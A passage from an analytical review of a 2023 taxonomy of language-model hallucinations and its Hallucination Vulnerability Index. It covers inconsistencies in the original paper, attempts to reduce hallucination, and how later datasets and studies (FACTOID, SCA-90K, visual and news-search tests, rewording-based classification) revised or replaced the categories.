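The appendix includes a table of HVI scores for every model in each category, separately for true and false prompts, and it conflicts with some of the conclusions in the main text. Rawte and colleagues write that virtual voice "significantly increases from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4", but in the table GPT-3.5 scores 8 for virtual voice and GPT-4 scores 0, after both kinds of prompt. They also write that geographic errors and invented people (golems) are rare in smaller models such as T5 and Dolly. But after true prompts, T5 scores 55 for geographic errors, and Dolly scores 59 for geographic errors and 54 for golems.

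The category scores in the table are also hard to reconcile with the sentence counts. After true prompts, acronym ambiguity is the rarest category, with 1,225 sentences across all 15 models, yet every model scores between 66 and 83 for it. Virtual voice is the most common, with 28,050 sentences, yet seven of the models score 0. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model makes each kind of error.

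The paper is inconsistent about model size too. An early passage says that larger models are more susceptible to hallucination and promises evidence, but the later discussion concludes that size has no direct relationship with HVI and that other factors must be involved. The second view fits the table better. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scores higher than OPT, with 175 billion, in most categories. (The size listed for GPT-4, 170 trillion, is not a figure that OpenAI published.)

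Low scores need caution because a model can avoid false statements by stating very little. After false prompts, T5 scores 0 for wrong numbers and wrong acronyms, while GPT-4 scores 36 and 67. It's hard to believe that T5 knew more than GPT-4. It probably wrote less that anyone could check.

### Two attempts to reduce hallucination

Rawte and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing hallucination, partly to see whether different categories respond to different treatments. If the categories did respond differently, that would be a good reason to have them.

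One method uses a small language model to find words in the text that were hard to predict, on the theory that models are more likely to invent things where they are uncertain. Another small model then replaces those words. Rawte and colleagues tried all 16 pairings of four small models. For GPT-3's output, the best pairing reduced hallucination by 10.66.

The examples show that such a reduction can involve losing information or changing a passage's meaning. The edited passage about oil rigs reports "a total of number wells in operation worldwide", which removes the false figure without supplying a correct one. In the earthquake passage, Hasan Cetin becomes "local rescuer person". This removes the golem, but his joy at seeing survivors come back to life also becomes fear.

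Six annotators judged the results on 2,000 samples, and Rawte and colleagues conclude that word replacement works mainly on simpler categories such as acronyms and numbers. With true prompts, GPT-4's acronym score fell from 80 to 69 and its number score from 64 to 59. But nine of the 15 models showed no change in any category with true prompts. GPT-3 is one of the nine, and its scores didn't change with false prompts either, despite the reported drop of 10.66.

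The six models that improved after true prompts all scored 0 for virtual voice beforehand, and four of them scored 0 for time wrap, so the method had little room to reduce those categories. The apparent difference between simple and complex categories may therefore only reflect which models the method happened to work on.

The other method checks facts by searching Google for the prompt, picking the 20 most relevant sentences from the results, and using a separate model to judge whether they support or refute each sentence of the reply. A person then reviews the reply sentences that are refuted or lack enough information, about 26% of the total. The drops are much larger with this method. For GPT-3 after true prompts, time wrap fell from 92 to 38 and virtual voice from 89 to 45, while numeric nuisance fell only from 80 to 64.

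However, Rawte and colleagues didn't measure whether the reviewers fixed anything. They assumed that a sentence rewritten by a person would contain no hallucination, so the "after" scores reflect how many bad sentences the checker flagged. People also make mistakes, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Factuality of Large Language Models* that relying on human judgment where automatic retrieval can't settle a claim may introduce annotation bias.

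The result is more interesting as a test of detection. The checker seems to have caught people and events placed in the wrong period far more often than wrong numbers. As a partial explanation, Rawte and colleagues say the checker can tell Barack Obama from Joe Biden but struggles with similar names such as AI and AAAI, whereas word replacement can handle 1789 in place of 1889. This difference in detection is the paper's best evidence that the categories are useful for more than description, since someone choosing a fact-checking tool would want to know which kinds of error it misses. However, the formula used to calculate the scores doesn't work, which weakens the evidence.

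## How has the scheme fared in later research?

Two 2024 papers by groups that included several of the scheme's authors kept only four of its six categories and gave them plainer names. *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting* (Rawte, Priya et al., 2024) tests whether rewording a prompt reduces hallucination. *FACtual enTailment fOr hallucInation Detection* (Rawte, Tonmoy et al., 2024) introduces FACTOID, a dataset for training programs to detect false statements.

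In the FACTOID paper, Rawte and colleagues dropped acronym ambiguity and virtual voice, which they described as "a few rare categories". Acronym ambiguity was rare, but virtual voice had been the largest category in HILT, with 39% of the hallucinated sentences after true prompts. They don't say why they dropped it, but it may be because they made new false sentences by swapping names, places and numbers, and an invented quotation has no single word to swap.

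Both groups also dropped most of the other two dimensions, leaving a list of four descriptions where the original scheme allowed 72. They studied only hallucinations that followed true prompts, which excluded silver linings, and they didn't use the intrinsic and extrinsic labels or the degrees of severity in their counts.

### The same categories, a different mix

The table gives the new names and compares the true-prompt half of HILT with SCA-90K, which Rawte, Priya and colleagues labelled for their rewording study. The percentages are shares of these four types only.

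| 2023 name | Name in SCA-90K | Name in FACTOID | Share in HILT | Share in SCA-90K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated golem | Person | Imaginary figure | 36% | 11% |
| Geographic erratum | Location | Place | 31% | 36% |
| Numeric nuisance | Number | Bothersome numbers | 17% | 13% |
| Time wrap | Time | Temporal issue | 16% | 40% |

Time errors went from the rarest type to the most common, and the reverse happened with invented people. This is surprising, because the two datasets should be similar. Both teams used *New York Times* tweets as prompts, collected 2,500 passages per model and gave annotators similar guidelines. SCA-90K covers 21 models instead of 15, but 14 of them are in both datasets.

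After true prompts, SCA-90K has fewer invented people, or golems, than HILT (9,570 against 14,850), despite containing more passages. The new models can't easily explain this fall. Unless GPT-3, the one model left out, produced over a third of HILT's golems, annotators must have found fewer in the output of the 14 models common to both datasets. Dropping the virtual voice category should, if anything, have raised the number, since annotators no longer had a competing label for made-up speakers.

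The boundary between the number and time categories may have changed. The 2023 definition of numeric nuisance includes dates, while the SCA-90K definition mentions only ages. SCA-90K's example of a time error is a reply that dated the shooting down of a Chinese spy balloon to April 2020 instead of February 2023. But the datasets still differ if we merge the two categories, which together make up 33% of the errors in HILT and 53% of those in SCA-90K.

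All four SCA-90K counts are multiples of 15, and 11 of HILT's 12 counts for true prompts are multiples of 75. Tallies of individual sentences would almost never do that by chance. The researchers may have labelled a sample and scaled up the results, but neither paper describes this step.

So we can't tell from the comparison whether newer models confuse dates more often. Two teams with some of the same members, working in nearly the same way, got very different mixes of errors, so neither mix is good evidence of what language models in general get wrong.

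The rewording experiment is some evidence for the categories. Rawte and colleagues generated up to five paraphrases of each prompt, chose the one their measure rated easiest for the model to take in, and used a program to score how well search results supported the reply. The average support score rose from 0.22 to 0.36 for numbers and from 0.29 to 0.44 for time, but only from 0.52 to 0.59 for places and from 0.63 to 0.65 for people. If rewording helps with some kinds of error more than others, that's a reason to distinguish them. However, numbers and time also had the most room to improve, and a gain of 0.14 is hard to interpret because the program's scores for "support", "refute" and "neutral" don't add up to 1.

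### An automatic version of the index

FACTOID contains about 2 million pairs of texts. A detector trained on it must determine whether one text supports or refutes the other, mark the conflicting words and name the type of hallucination. To get enough examples, Rawte and colleagues took hallucinated sentences from HILT and used programs to paraphrase and alter them. For time errors, they replaced a president with one from 50 to 150 years before the event. A sentence about the Obama administration shutting down the Amber Alert program in 2013 became one about the Jefferson administration.

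A language model is unlikely to make that mistake unprompted, so a detector may learn to catch absurdities and still miss ordinary errors. A random change also doesn't always produce a falsehood. One example changes an 8% cut in Twitter's workforce to a 10% cut, but the 2023 paper gives roughly 10% as the correct figure. Time errors were the hardest type for the detector to classify, at 66%. Rawte and colleagues give the detector's average gain in accuracy over earlier methods as 40% in their abstract and 30% in their list of contributions.

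They then used the detector to automate the Hallucination Vulnerability Index. They ran 15 models on 2,500 HILT prompts and let the detector do the labelling. Without a summation sign that again seems to be a mistake, the new formula is:

$$HVI_{auto} = \frac{100}{U}\Big[\delta_{BN}H_{BN} + \delta_{TI}H_{TI} + \delta_{IF}H_{IF} + \delta_{P}H_{P}\Big]$$

U is the number of sentences. Each H is presumably the number of sentences with one type of hallucination (bothersome numbers, temporal issues, imaginary figures and places), and each delta is a weight. More errors now raise the score, which fixes the worst fault of the original index. When all the weights are 1, as in the first pass, the score is the percentage of sentences that the detector flags.

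As before, the final weights depend on which other models are compared, not on any judgment about which errors do the most harm. A model that often invents quotations might score well because the detector has no category for them.

Replacing annotators with a program can also change what the index measures. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers to factual questions. Two people agreed strongly (a kappa of 0.81), while every automatic method agreed with a person substantially less. The programs tended to flag correct answers that added a true detail missing from the reference answer. In effect, they applied the older source-based test when the researchers wanted a factual one. Language models used as labelers usually agreed more with people when prompted to judge factual correctness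 instead of support from the reference. The study didn't test the FACTOID detector, but that detector also compares one text with another, so it may have the same problem.

### Eight new categories for images

The 2023 categories did not transfer well to models that describe pictures. Rani, Rawte and colleagues (2024) gave *New York Times* photographs to eight such models, asking three for captions and five to answer questions. Four annotators reviewed 2,000 examples and settled on eight categories, two of which have counterparts in the 2023 scheme. Geographic erratum kept its name but now means misidentifying a place or landmark in the picture, and numeric discrepancy means miscounting the things shown. The other six are new and include misreading text in an image, getting a person's gender wrong and describing things unrelated to the picture.

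New categories are reasonable here, since a photograph gives a model different ways to go wrong. But an old problem came back. Rani and colleagues report that annotators were confused when an example fitted two or more categories, and they still chose not to allow multiple labels. They also found further types of hallucination and left them out as rare. A later version, by Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, keeps the same eight and adds a visual counterpart of the HVI. (In both abstracts the eight are "orientations", a word that in 2023 meant something else.)

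Other researchers would need the data to check any of this. Rawte and colleagues described HILT as publicly available in 2023, but it is unclear whether anyone can still download the whole dataset. Only small parts of its successors are public. In late 2024, the copy of FACTOID that Rawte and colleagues put on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had fewer than 1,000 rows. For the visual dataset, they linked to a sample and promised the rest "upon acceptance".

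### A test on news documents

The most informative outside test comes from journalism research. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) studied what kinds of mistakes AI tools make when reporters use them to search documents. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers.

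The researchers tested three tools in July and August 2025: ChatGPT running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. Newer models have since replaced these. Each tool answered five queries, from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to detailed questions about particular court cases. The researchers repeated the queries with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. This gave 40 responses, and one of the three researchers labelled them all, sentence by sentence, with the 2023 scheme.

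Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Responses with hallucinations usually had more than one, and the averages given for each tool imply a total of about 36 hallucinations.

Hagar and colleagues classified almost all of the hallucinations they found as "miscellaneous". The tools overinterpreted documents, for instance by describing an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated that. They also dropped attributions, for instance by presenting a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, as fact. They seldom got a name, a place or a number wrong. Hagar and colleagues suggest adding one category for overinterpretation and another for dropped attributions.

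The few errors that fit a named category were several invented quotations and one wrongly expanded acronym. The original team had dropped both categories the year before, and the four it kept would have described almost none of the errors in this study.

The 2023 scheme fits poorly partly because it compares output with the world, whereas Hagar and colleagues compared each response with the documents supplied, as summarization researchers do. None of the scheme's six categories covers a true statement with its source removed. For example, a senator's claim about TikTok might well be true, but a reporter would still need to know that a senator made it.

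The degree scale was more useful. Half of the hallucinations were moderate and five (14%) were alarming, which leaves about a third as mild. In one alarming case, ChatGPT claimed that a TikTok ban would be a reciprocal measure against Chinese policy, which did not appear in the document it cited. But Hagar and colleagues had to reword the scale, defining "mild" as questionable superficial details added to correct information, "moderate" as plausible but clearly false facts, and "alarming" as fundamental distortion or complete fabrication. This adds a third definition of degree to the two in the 2023 paper. Only one person annotated the hallucinations, so it is unclear whether a second would have chosen the same grades.

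Hagar and colleagues report no results by orientation. Their queries asked for information without asserting anything, so silver-lining hallucinations could hardly have occurred. The study is also small and covers one topic, and they treat its error rates as a rough guide.

### Other researchers built their own lists

Other researchers seem to have rarely used the full scheme, and those who want fine categories have tended to make new ones. For example, *HAD* (2025), a paper on training models to detect hallucinations, has its own classes. One is for misinterpreted facts, including confusion between time periods, people or events. It would cover both Obama's presidency during the war in Ukraine and the out-of-date mayor of Providence, which the 2023 scheme puts in separate categories. Another class, for fabricated entities, includes invented concepts and objects as well as people, so Putin's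 imaginary secret service would fit easily.

The Arabic dataset *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) has 22 fine-grained types in five groups. Its annotators labelled stretches of text instead of whole responses, so they could mark both a wrong name and a fabricated source in one answer. They therefore avoided the choice that annotators faced with the Eiffel Tower sentence in 2023. Context inconsistency, a group with no equivalent in the 2023 scheme, accounted for 27.4% of the labelled stretches.

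Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed the main datasets for testing hallucination detectors and found several classes that recur under different names, such as contradicting the source, adding unsupported material and getting a name or circumstance wrong. They describe HILT's scheme among the task-specific ones but match none of its categories with those of other schemes. Geographic erratum and numeric nuisance look like natural candidates for the class of wrong names and circumstances. Matching the categories may be difficult partly because a golem can either contradict a source or merely add to it, and the label doesn't distinguish the two.

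### Sorting errors by whether rewording helps

Kim and colleagues classify a model's wrong answers by how it responds when asked again. They reword the question in up to 30 ways, varying the instructions and settings but adding no hints. If any version produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation". If the model never answers correctly but admits uncertainty at least once, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

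Their audit helps explain why they exclude uncertainty. Of the 91 papers they examined, only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as different from estimating a model's uncertainty. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one thought researchers should separate the two, but only four had done so in their own work.

The two types of error responded differently to remedies. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, using two fairly small models and short factual questions. On average, the seven methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information did better on confabulations but still corrected only about 20%. When the models were allowed to answer "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, because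 most of them turned into admissions of uncertainty.

The line between semantic illusions and confabulations is less firm than one might assume from their names. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one rewording of the question correctly, and the typical question in that group got a correct answer in only 17% of rewordings for one model and 13% for the other. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Testing more rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit. They found that about ten rewordings give fairly stable labels.

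Unlike the 2023 categories, this method needs repeated access to the model and a known right answer, so nobody could use it on a news passage of unknown origin. If the reply that Ward Stone died at 94 is labelled "numeric nuisance", a reader knows to check the figures. Kim and colleagues would ask the model for his age at death in ten different ways, and if it never gave the correct answer, 84, they would conclude that it probably needs an outside source. But their labels don't record what kind of detail was wrong, so their results can't confirm the hint from "Sorry, Come Again?" that rewording helps more with numbers and dates than with names.
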